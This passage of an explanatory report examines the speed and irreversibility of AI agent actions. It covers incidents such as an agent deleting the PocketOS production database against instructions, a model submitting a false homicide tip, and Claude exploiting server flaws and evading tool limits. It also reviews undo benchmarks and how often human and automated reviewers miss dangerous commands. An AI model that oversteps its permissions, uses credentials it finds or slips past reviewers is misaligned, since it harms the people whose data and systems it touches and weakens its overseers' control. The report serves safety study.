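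| Registry tools in the irreversible class | 21.5% | Waghmare and Sufi |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% | Anthropic |
| Developer objections that involved damage hard to reverse | 0.07% | Tang and colleagues |

These figures are compatible because a company can give an agent a payment tool that it uses once a month and a file editor that it uses all day. The 0.8% is also a share of all calls, including those that only read. If 62% of calls only read, the same as the share of read-only tools in the registry, about 2.1% of the calls that changed something would be irreversible. That is still far below the 57% for tools, which suggests that agents mostly use milder tools, or use powerful ones in milder ways.

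Multiplying these figures together would not give a reliable estimate of the rate of harm, because they come from different agents and use different definitions. The last row, for instance, is a share of complaints, not of actions.

### Size, reach, reversibility and accumulation

Most single actions seem to have small consequences. Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Deploying patches to live web applications averaged 3.6. Among the examples Anthropic lists, the highest average was 6.0, for building hidden ways to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many calls of this kind were tests.

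Neither an average nor a large sample can establish an upper limit on *h*, the most damage that one action can do. If disasters occurred in three calls per million, a random sample of a million calls would still have a 5% chance of containing none. At that rate, a company whose agents made a million calls a day would average three disasters a day.

Deployed agents sometimes cause serious harm that the user did not explicitly request, such as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged as suspicious. It found such harm in 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those with automatic checking. The rates for all sessions should be much lower, since Anthropic examined only flagged ones.

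None of these studies measured how many people or machines an action reached. Indirect evidence suggests that reach depends on where an agent works. Tang and colleagues found that 7.8% of the damage done by command-line agents was outside the project, compared with 1.6% for agents inside a code editor. Command-line agents more often deploy software or call outside services. Such work is becoming more common. Anthropic reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent deploying, configuring or running software rose from 14% to 21% in seven months.

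The agents that Richards and colleagues studied are more tightly restricted. Each session runs in a fresh, temporary copy of the project, and developers can reject the changes the agent proposes. An agent that wrecks its copy wastes some computing time but leaves the original project unharmed. The agents' file edits are as large as elsewhere, but people have limited what those edits can affect.

The evidence on reversibility supports letting many calls run unchecked, because most appear either to change nothing or to be reversible. But Claude judged each call from what had happened up to that point, and a reversible action can become irreversible once other people rely on it. The share of calls still reversible when somebody notices a mistake could therefore be lower than 99.2%.

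Accumulation is the least studied of the four. The customer data consist of unconnected calls, and none of the studies measures detection time. The GitHub logs record each session's calls in order, with their details and results, so researchers could use them to count how many irreversible actions an agent takes in a row.

Claude Code has one cumulative limit. Anthropic says the tool returns to manual approval after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This limits how often an agent can attempt actions the check flags as dangerous, but not the total effect of the actions it allows.

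## Incident reports of fast agent actions with lasting effects

None of the studies of deployed agents measured how long it took people to notice that something had gone wrong. Reports of individual incidents sometimes include this, because the people involved write down when the problem happened and when they found out. In 2026 an agent deleted a company's database, and its owner noticed within ten minutes. Another agent sent the police a false tip about a murder, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

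### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The database held those companies' live data, and PocketOS kept it with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Press accounts sometimes confuse the companies involved. For example, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly names Anthropic as Cursor's operator.

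The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, described the events on X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, they happened in this order:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes before customers see them.
2. It found that a credential didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage.
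3. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He complains that Railway offers no way to restrict a token, which Railway's head of solutions disputes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists four levels of access and explains that Crane's token had the broadest, which covers everything in an account. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice clear.

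Both men may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's narrower tokens mostly restrict where a program can act, for instance to one project or environment. Crane also wanted to restrict what a program could do, so that a token for managing web addresses could be used for nothing else. A token limited to the production environment could apparently still have been used to delete the production volume.

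Railway's website already had a protection that would have helped, a 48-hour window to cancel a volume deletion made there. The API, the interface for other software, deleted volumes immediately with no undo, because automated scripts had long relied on it to carry out requests at once. CrowdStrike had made a similar choice when it released program code in stages but sent its faster updates to everyone.

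The agent had instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked, but these did not prevent the deletion the way a delay might have. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action whether or not it is true. There is better evidence that the rules existed, because Crane found the agent's account of them consistent with Cursor's documentation and PocketOS's own project rules.

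### What PocketOS got back

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive and Abdelwahab. But a single request had already done all the damage, so even noticing after ten seconds would not have saved the volume.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they seemed to have been deleted too. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

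Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed that the deleted data was recovered. Mallett places the recovery two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster.

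The lost data was therefore recoverable, but neither the agent nor Crane could restore it without Railway's help. Waghmare and Sufi would put such an action in their hard-to-recover class. The disruption was a separate harm. A rental company that turned a customer away on Saturday could not get that booking back when the data returned, although PocketOS could compensate the company. This harm kept growing after Crane noticed the deletion, so quick detection did not keep it small.

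Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well. With this change, Crane would have had almost two days to cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab's claim that the same problem can't happen again is fair for volumes deleted through the API. But an agent that can log in to a database can also empty it with an ordinary database command, which a delay on deleting volumes would presumably not prevent.

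### A report of 48,218 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* presents the deletion as an allegation. The claim is too weak to establish what caused the deletion, how soon the developer noticed or whether the files were recovered.

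The figures are still useful as an illustration. They imply that the agent deleted about 468 files a second. Losing one file is usually a small problem, so the damage came from the number of deletions, much as Knight Capital's losses came from the number of trades. A limit of 100 deletions would have stopped the agent after about a fifth of a second, with 99.8% of the files intact.

The limit would have to count files, because an agent can delete a whole folder with one shell command, and a program that counted tool calls might allow it as a single call. The PocketOS incident involved the same problem, but more severe. The agent deleted one volume with one request, so no limit on the number of requests could have helped. A limit on the number of customer records deleted might have helped, but a hosting company that can see only a block of storage may not know how many records it contains.

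Whether an agent has taken one large action or many small ones therefore depends partly on what is counted. Files and customer records are better units than tool calls because they are closer to what people would mind losing.

### The false police tip

The Philadelphia police run a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, that collects tips about open homicide cases. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to generate example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

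Unlike the PocketOS task, this request could easily lead to a harmful action, because an obvious example task on a page built around a form is to fill in the form. The model should have recognised that a false tip could mislead a murder investigation, but whoever designed the exercise had also let it act on real websites.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Fortune and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) both report that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, though Landymore gives 8 October. The police were best placed to discard the tip, but Anthropic took 81 days to tell them about it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

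The tip did little damage because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Officers found it in the site's records after Anthropic's call. No recovery was needed, but the damage was limited by the website's spam filter, which Anthropic had no part in. A more convincing tip might have got past the filter. If a detective had then spent a week on it, or told the victim's family about a new lead, a correction in October could not have undone that.

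Anthropic needed either a block on submitting forms to real websites or a person to approve each submission. A delay like Railway's would not have been enough, because the form, if held for 48 hours, would still have gone out ten weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

### Why detection took so long

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and other incidents into four categories: Claude ran commands on other people's servers by exploiting basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit in its web tool. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police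 did confirm that the tip never reached them.

Anthropic had a record of its models' actions all along. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델 행동 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, the company found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts from July onwards. Staff began with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, and only later reviewed tests in which Anthropic had deliberately allowed it. The detection time depended largely on when somebody decided to read a given set of transcripts. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff had received emails about the error but generally did not read them.

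Detection can be slow even when an agent hides nothing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). In its later assessment, Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

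Testing also multiplies small actions. Park notes that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs will do so about ten times in a thousand, and on the live internet each repetition can affect a real website. In the mildest example, several Claude models used free link shorteners on web addresses that were too long for their tool. A single short link puts almost no burden on the service. Anthropic noticed the practice itself, and the operator of one service, da.gd, also reported it.

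Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. This very effectively limits what an agent can reach, but web search tests are hard to imitate offline, and other companies run them on the live internet, so Anthropic's results would no longer be comparable. The company also believes that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. That may help with carelessly written tasks like the one in Philadelphia, but the PocketOS agent broke a clear instruction.

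### Access that nobody meant to give

In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the configuration file of a local government's map website and used it to request data directly from the server. The PocketOS agent had also found a token and used it for a purpose its owner never intended.

An agent can also get access without a token. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a scientific analysis that needed a public tool on a university's server, but the tool returned an error. According to Park, the model used a script on the server to extract the tool's code. It then ran its calculation through an injection flaw, by sending text that the server mistakenly executed as a command.

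These cases make an agent's authority harder to quantify. A helicopter's actuator can't extend its own range of travel, but an agent's authority includes every credential and security flaw it can find and use. The tools it was given therefore set only a lower limit on that authority.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the loss at PocketOS on a decision to give the agent access to the production system. On Crane's account, nobody made that decision. But PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, so the agent had access anyway.

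### Money

The PocketOS agent's deletion disrupted the company's billing, although the agent moved no money. After Crane restored the old backup, customers who had joined in the previous three months were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe kept charging them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix, although Railway's recovery of the full data probably shortened the work.

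In Anthropic's tests, Claude got around several restrictions, including fees for data. When this happens, the data's owner loses a payment and may never find out, because there is no failed transaction to investigate.

Both harms are side effects, so neither shows how much an agent could lose through a mistaken payment or trade. Knight Capital's $460 million loss is a better guide to the possible scale. Conventional software caused that loss, but an agent with a trading account could send orders through the same kind of connection.

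A mistaken payment should be easier to detect than a false tip because it appears in the company's accounts. But somebody has to compare those accounts with what the company owed, and a dishonest recipient may have moved the money by then.

### Action time and detection time

| Incident | Time taken by the action | Time until someone noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 9 seconds | Under 10 minutes | Data recovered after about two days |
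| Reported deletion of 48,218 files | 103 seconds | Not established | Not established |
| Philadelphia police tip | One form, probably seconds or minutes | 72 days for Anthropic, 81 for the police | Website marked the tip as spam |

Nobody could have stepped in during the action at PocketOS or the one in Philadelphia. At PocketOS, detection may have taken up to 67 times as long as the action. In Philadelphia, even if the model needed a whole minute to fill in the form, Anthropic took more than 100,000 times as long to detect it.

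Crane noticed quickly because his customers' software stopped working. A false tip is much harder to detect because it breaks nothing at the sender's end, and the recipient has no reason to report a message that looks like ordinary spam. An average detection time across all of a company's agents would hide this difference, and the fast detection of outages could make slow supervision of messages look adequate.

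The nine seconds cover only part of what the agent did at PocketOS. Before the deletion, it had decided on a fix that nobody requested and searched unrelated files for a token. Those steps changed nothing in the database, so a supervisor who caught the search could have prevented the loss. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by building on it. Such a chain of actions also leaves a chance to intervene, if something checks the early steps and can stop the later ones.

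### Would a person or a script have done the same?

Many engineers would call the PocketOS incident an ordinary failure of permissions and backups. Abdelwahab himself makes part of this argument, noting that Railway's API responded to the agent as it would have to an automated deployment script. Large deletions can also happen without an agent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* describes how Google's cloud service deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. UniSuper had kept backups elsewhere, but PocketOS had not done so recently enough.

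This is right about prevention. A narrower token or a 48-hour delay would have protected the database from anyone, and a recent backup outside Railway would have made the loss much smaller. All three precautions were familiar long before AI agents.

It is less convincing about how the request came to be sent. A script written to manage web addresses does only that, even if its token allows much more. Crane's token was dangerous from the day he created it, but the danger stayed dormant, as it had with Knight's old trading function, until an agent looked for a way to delete a volume. Careless permissions that were reasonably safe while only scripts used them may not be safe once an agent can read the same files.

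A person could have made the agent's mistake, but Abdelwahab thinks that is less likely, because people generally know the difference between staging and production and stop to ask for help after an error, whereas an agent tends to carry on. He offers no figures, and his company has a reason to emphasise the agent's role. Tang and colleagues found that coding agents rarely fixed their errors until a developer objected. This gives some support to his point about what agents do after an error, but it doesn't compare them with people.

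The objection doesn't apply well to the Philadelphia case. The website worked as intended, since a tip line has to accept messages from strangers, and a backup can't undo someone having read a message. The police need a filter anyway, because a prankster could have sent the same tip. But they can't close the form to everyone, so only the company that runs the agent could have prevented the submission.

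### Rates, successes and harm that nobody reports

Very few irreversible tool calls make the news, so the rate of harmful ones can't be estimated from incident reports. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, but that doesn't show whether agents wrongly delete a production database once in a thousand sessions or once in a hundred million.

Limits that work produce few incident reports, as with aircraft and grids. If Railway's API had already delayed deletions in April, Crane could have cancelled the request and probably would not have written a long public post about it.

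Incident databases also add errors. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", while the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page on the same event mentions that Railway helped recover the data. A researcher who combined the two databases without checking could count the incident twice, once as a lasting loss and once as a repaired one.

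Incident reports omit harm that nobody notices. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic knew only because its staff had reread old transcripts. A company that never rereads its transcripts will have fewer incidents to disclose, even if its agents behave worse.

The same problem distorts the detection times. If an agent sent a misleading message in July 2026 and nobody notices it for a year, no 2026 report can include it. The incidents known so far are the ones people found relatively soon, so typical detection times for quiet errors may well be longer than 72 days.

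## Experiments on undoing agent actions and on stopping them first

Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, which made mistakes like the PocketOS agent's reversible without changing the agent. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has acted, only changes of this kind can make the action easier to undo, because even a very capable model can't unsend an email. Researchers have since tested how well agents' actions can be undone, and how well people and programs stop irreversible actions before they happen.

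### What a change of mind costs

Zhai and colleagues consider a user who changes a request while the agent is still working on it. They sort the agent's actions into four classes and work out what it takes to reverse an action that conflicts with the new request.

| Class | Example | Cost of reversing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | None, because nothing changed |
| Reversible | Creating a file | The cost of the inverse action, usually small |
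| Compensable | Booking a ticket | Always more than zero |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent can't fully meet the new request at any cost |

Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that change nothing.

The proof is short because each cost follows from the definition of its class, so it can't show which class a real action belongs to. The claim about better models is right about actions that have already happened, but a better planner could put irreversible steps later in the task with the same tools, which is one of the remedies Zhai and colleagues suggest. At PocketOS, a better model might never have sent the deletion, but once the agent had sent it, only Railway's spare copies could help.

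A less convincing corollary is that if a quarter of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, at least a quarter of its actions will on average be hard to undo. This would follow if agents used all their tools equally often, but the measurements above suggest that they use irreversible ones much less often than the others.

Zhai and colleagues tested their approach on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps. In one, an agent has already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. Their method finds the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new request, compensates for it and plans again from there. Here it kept eight completed steps and compensated for one.

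Over 144 runs per method with the model DeepSeek-V3, this approach threw away an average of 0.78 completed actions, compared with 11.41 for cancelling everything and starting again. Their results were of similar quality, scoring 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 respectively. An agent that knew the final request from the start scored 3.79, so neither method fully made up for the late change.

The tools were simulated, and each new request contradicted an action that could be compensated. The test therefore measured how much work an agent can save when compensation is available, not whether a real restaurant would return the deposit.

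### Restoring files, code and databases

In tests on real software, Waghmare and Sufi found that an undo can do damage even when it meets their three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to restore it and no outside involvement.

Suppose an agent changes a price in the first paragraph of a document, and a colleague then adds a delivery date to the third. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brings back the old price but also erases the delivery date. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and undoes only the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an edit on four small text files and got the same results on every file.

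| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to sort out | Leaves the file for a person to sort out |

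Merging therefore keeps some edits reversible after other people have built on them, but not when the changes overlap.

Similar problems arise in Git, the system in which most programmers record versions of their code as "commits". Undoing the last commit works immediately after the agent makes it. But if a contributor has since added another commit, the same command removes the contributor's commit from the top of the history and leaves the agent's in place. In another test, the agent committed while Git was halfway through merging two versions. The undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. Waghmare and Sufi had labelled this tool restorable, but their experiment showed that this is true only under a condition the label omitted.

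In one test with SQLite, a small database program, the agent creates a table, somebody adds a row to it, and the undo deletes the table. The database now exactly matches its earlier state, so a check that only compared the two states would report a perfect recovery, even though the row is gone. A good check also has to confirm that work done after the agent's action is still there.

SQLite also provides the best evidence that better tools can make an irreversible action reversible. The registry classes the row-update tool as irreversible because each update takes effect at once and a later rollback command does nothing. But when the researchers saved the old values first, they could restore them. Their reverse command changed a row only if it still held the agent's value, so any later change by someone else stayed in place.

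Whether closing a browser tab loses a draft depends on both the page and the browser. Reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. If the page had been saving every change to the browser's local storage, the text came back in all three. An agent that knows only that its tool closes tabs therefore can't tell whether closing one will destroy someone's unsaved writing.

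Undoing is also easier when an agent's changes are kept in a separate area until they are accepted, because nobody can rely on a change that hasn't taken effect. *Cordon* (2026) describes such a system, which took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back a prepared failure over 15 trials. The computer's speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle to undoing an agent's actions, at least for files.

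None of this helps with a disclosure, such as a patient's diagnosis posted on a public page. Waghmare and Sufi did not include outside readers in their experiments, and there would have been little to test, since no command can delete a copy that a stranger has saved.

### Retrying after a lost reply

Before an agent can undo an action, it has to know whether the action happened. In one *UndoBench* task (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), an agent renews a subscription. If the payment service makes the charge but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees only an error. If it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

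Sah and colleagues ran each task with and without such a fault, using two small models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Without faults, the agents completed 83.5% of the runs. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials.

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Attaching keys raised the recovery rate on the subscription task from 40% to 100%. But the service checked the keys in only three of the 12 tasks. In five others, the service ignored them and every retry caused a duplicate. The average gain across all tasks was about 11 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0 to 24. This fits the argument of Zhai and colleagues, because the improvement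 came from the service, not the agent.

Stronger models may need this protection less. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 288 recovery runs without a duplicate and never tried to repeat a change after learning that the earlier request was still pending. These tasks differed from those in *UndoBench*, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The runs also covered only 24 tasks, so they weren't fully independent. Even 288 independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, which would cause many errors at a company that handles many payments. Still, the result suggests that a better model can make fewer mistakes that need reversing, even if each one is no easier to reverse.

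### Compensating transactions

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies Garcia-Molina and Salem's database idea to agents by pairing each step with another that makes up for it. In its example, an agent books a trip to Germany in five steps: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outward flight. It works backwards because later bookings depend on earlier ones. The airline may keep a fee, in which case the traveller gets back most of their money but not all of it.

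The paper's experiments consist of four scheduling problems, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner after one flight is delayed, and none of them tests these cancellations. They show that language models lose track of constraints when plans change. Claude 3.7's revised schedule, for example, left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home. These failures are evidence that an agent needs a reliable record of its actions, but they provide little evidence about whether it can undo them.

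Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, later tested SagaLLM with failures that the task description had not mentioned. SagaLLM's published code did not run, and their message to its developers went unanswered, so they repaired the code themselves. They therefore compared a modified version of SagaLLM with a rival system of their own.

In the hardest task, an agent books flights for three people one at a time. The third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary agents failed all three attempts and the repaired SagaLLM succeeded in one. RAC, in which a conventional program logs every tool call and works backwards through the log, succeeded in two. When Perera and colleagues switched to the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but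 it is worrying that none of them could reliably cancel two simulated bookings.

An agent can also carry out far too many compensations. In a scheduling task with a permanent breakdown, Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits on planning rounds and computing. The system replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. These used only computing time because the task was simulated, but with real bookings each one could have incurred a fee. The undo procedure therefore needs a cumulative limit as much as the original actions do.

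If RAC can't find a compensating step for a tool, it assumes that the tool had no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. But the actions that most need attention often have no compensating step. The assumption would be wrong about a tool that publishes private documents, for example.

### Looking for a way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, propose finding the way back before allowing the action. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool can reverse it and how completely. When an agent wants to change something, POLAR proceeds as follows:

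1. It works backwards through the proposed calls and looks up an inverse for each.
2. It checks any conditions on those inverses against the current state of the database.
3. It scores each inverse from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score 1, a compensation scores less because something is lost, and an action with no inverse scores 0.
4. It gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step, and blocks the calls if that score is below 0.80.

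For example, cancelling a booking for a fee might score 0.81, which is just enough for approval. If the sequence also had a step with no inverse, the total would be 0 and POLAR would block it. The person who writes the list also sets the weights behind the scores, so a small change in how they judge those weights could reverse the decision. POLAR never carries out the inverse steps, so its approval is a prediction that recovery would work.

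The researchers tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran six models, with 150 attempts for each combination of model, business and safety method. They measured the average reward for completing tasks correctly, which POLAR raised in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points. But the best airline agent's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541, and one model's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

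Kang and colleagues also compared POLAR with a method that asks another language model to approve each change. POLAR scored higher with all six models on the airline tasks but lower in 10 of the 12 other combinations of model and task set. A direct test of whether a written list is a better guide to reversibility than a model's judgment is still needed, because the approving model was adapted from a method that reasons about what the user wants.

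Even the gains on the airline tasks may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. In a separate experiment, the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline list contains none, so POLAR blocked almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, slightly more than the 0.080 gained with the full version. Perera and colleagues point out that agents can succeed at some τ²-bench tasks by declining to act. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes could therefore score better simply because it can't make any.

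In the shop tasks, the calls that POLAR blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are ordinary requests for a change the customer wants to last. Irreversibility is a good reason to check an action more carefully, but it is poor evidence that the action is wrong. Kang and colleagues state that reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and they had no independent labels showing which of the blocked calls were harmful.

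### Approval gates and web pages

An approval gate can leave this judgement to somebody who knows what the user wanted, but it has to require approval for the right actions. A simple rule that requires approval for calls that change something, but not for reads, can miss leaks, because fetching a web page also sends out its address, which can contain text. An agent that has read a company's private messages could leak one by including it in the address of a page it requests from an attacker's website.

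Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes effect once the agent has read any data in a session. From then on, it treats every call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted the points where each rule would have paused the agent. In 949 of the runs, the test's designers had planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could trace 29 of the successes to a particular action.

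| Rule | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Take account of what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The session-aware rule paused 11 more harmful actions with nine more requests, but all 11 depend on treating a web fetch as a possible leak. When the researchers classed fetching as ordinary reading, the session-aware rule also paused only 18. Its advantage in this test therefore came from judging one kind of tool correctly, and a different set of attacks might have shown no advantage or a larger one.

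The extra requests are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks in a simulated workplace chat, where all 11 extra harmful actions occurred, requests rose 38%, from 34 to 47, over 21 harmless runs. Requests on office tasks fell by four, which partly offset this increase. A company whose agents browse the web all day can expect a larger increase than the overall 0.5%.

Better undo tools would have removed few of these interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi simulated a system that saved a copy of a private file before the agent added to it, so the addition no longer needed approval. Across the harmless runs, this removed one of 1,904 approval requests. Restoring a saved copy could not have reversed most of the actions that needed approval.

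### How well people and programs review actions

A pause prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses the action. Anthropic measured how often people do this with 1,053 paid testers who were using Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If reviewers had refused the 29 harmful actions in the replay at the same rate, they would have stopped about four.

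Tiredness or habit seems to be part of the reason, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the automatic reviewer it compared with the testers. But the gap is large, as the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

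Other published figures help show how far that 89% can be trusted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* evaluates an earlier version of the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent program for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test of Anthropic's program.

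| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 86.4% |
| Anthropic's program | The same commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's program, earlier version | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic's program, earlier version | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's program | Synthetic actions that went beyond what users wanted | 9.7% |
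| Anthropic's program, outside test | 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The 17% figure may be the most relevant to everyday mistakes, because it comes from actions that agents really attempted. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history. A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake if the request was vague.

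The 81% deserves less weight because it comes from a news report and the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, but it does reveal a gap. Anthropic's program doesn't check edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that developers can review them later. Many of the risky changes in the outside test were edits of this kind. An edit to a configuration file can be easy to reverse on a laptop and still take down a website if another program deploys it before a developer reviews it.

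Anthropic's experiment suggests that adding a human reviewer to a program makes little difference. The program missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the program's, as engineers who combine safety checks often hope. Together, the two reviewers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the program alone.

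False alarms matter too, because they make users more likely to switch the checks off. The earlier version of Anthropic's program blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It kept the rate low with two stages, a quick filter that flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and a slower review of the flagged actions. The slower review also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI, 9,280 needed no review because they stayed inside a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on the files and network connections the agent can use. The reviewing program checked the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Without the program, the user would have been interrupted 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have tricked the program into approving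 commands, and they don't expect such programs to provide firm guarantees.

In the formula *h* × *r* × *T*, a reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten lowers the rate at which harmful actions get through but leaves *h*, the damage that one of them can do, unchanged. If a missed command deletes the only copy of a database, the loss is the same as it would have been without a reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

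### From prepared tests to daily use

In a prepared test, researchers know which action was the mistake and can undo it at a convenient moment. Companies often have neither advantage. Anthropic needed 72 days to find the false police tip, and a busy database could receive thousands of changes in that time. In their experiments, Waghmare and Sufi allowed only one later change at a time and never let anyone edit a file while the undo was running.

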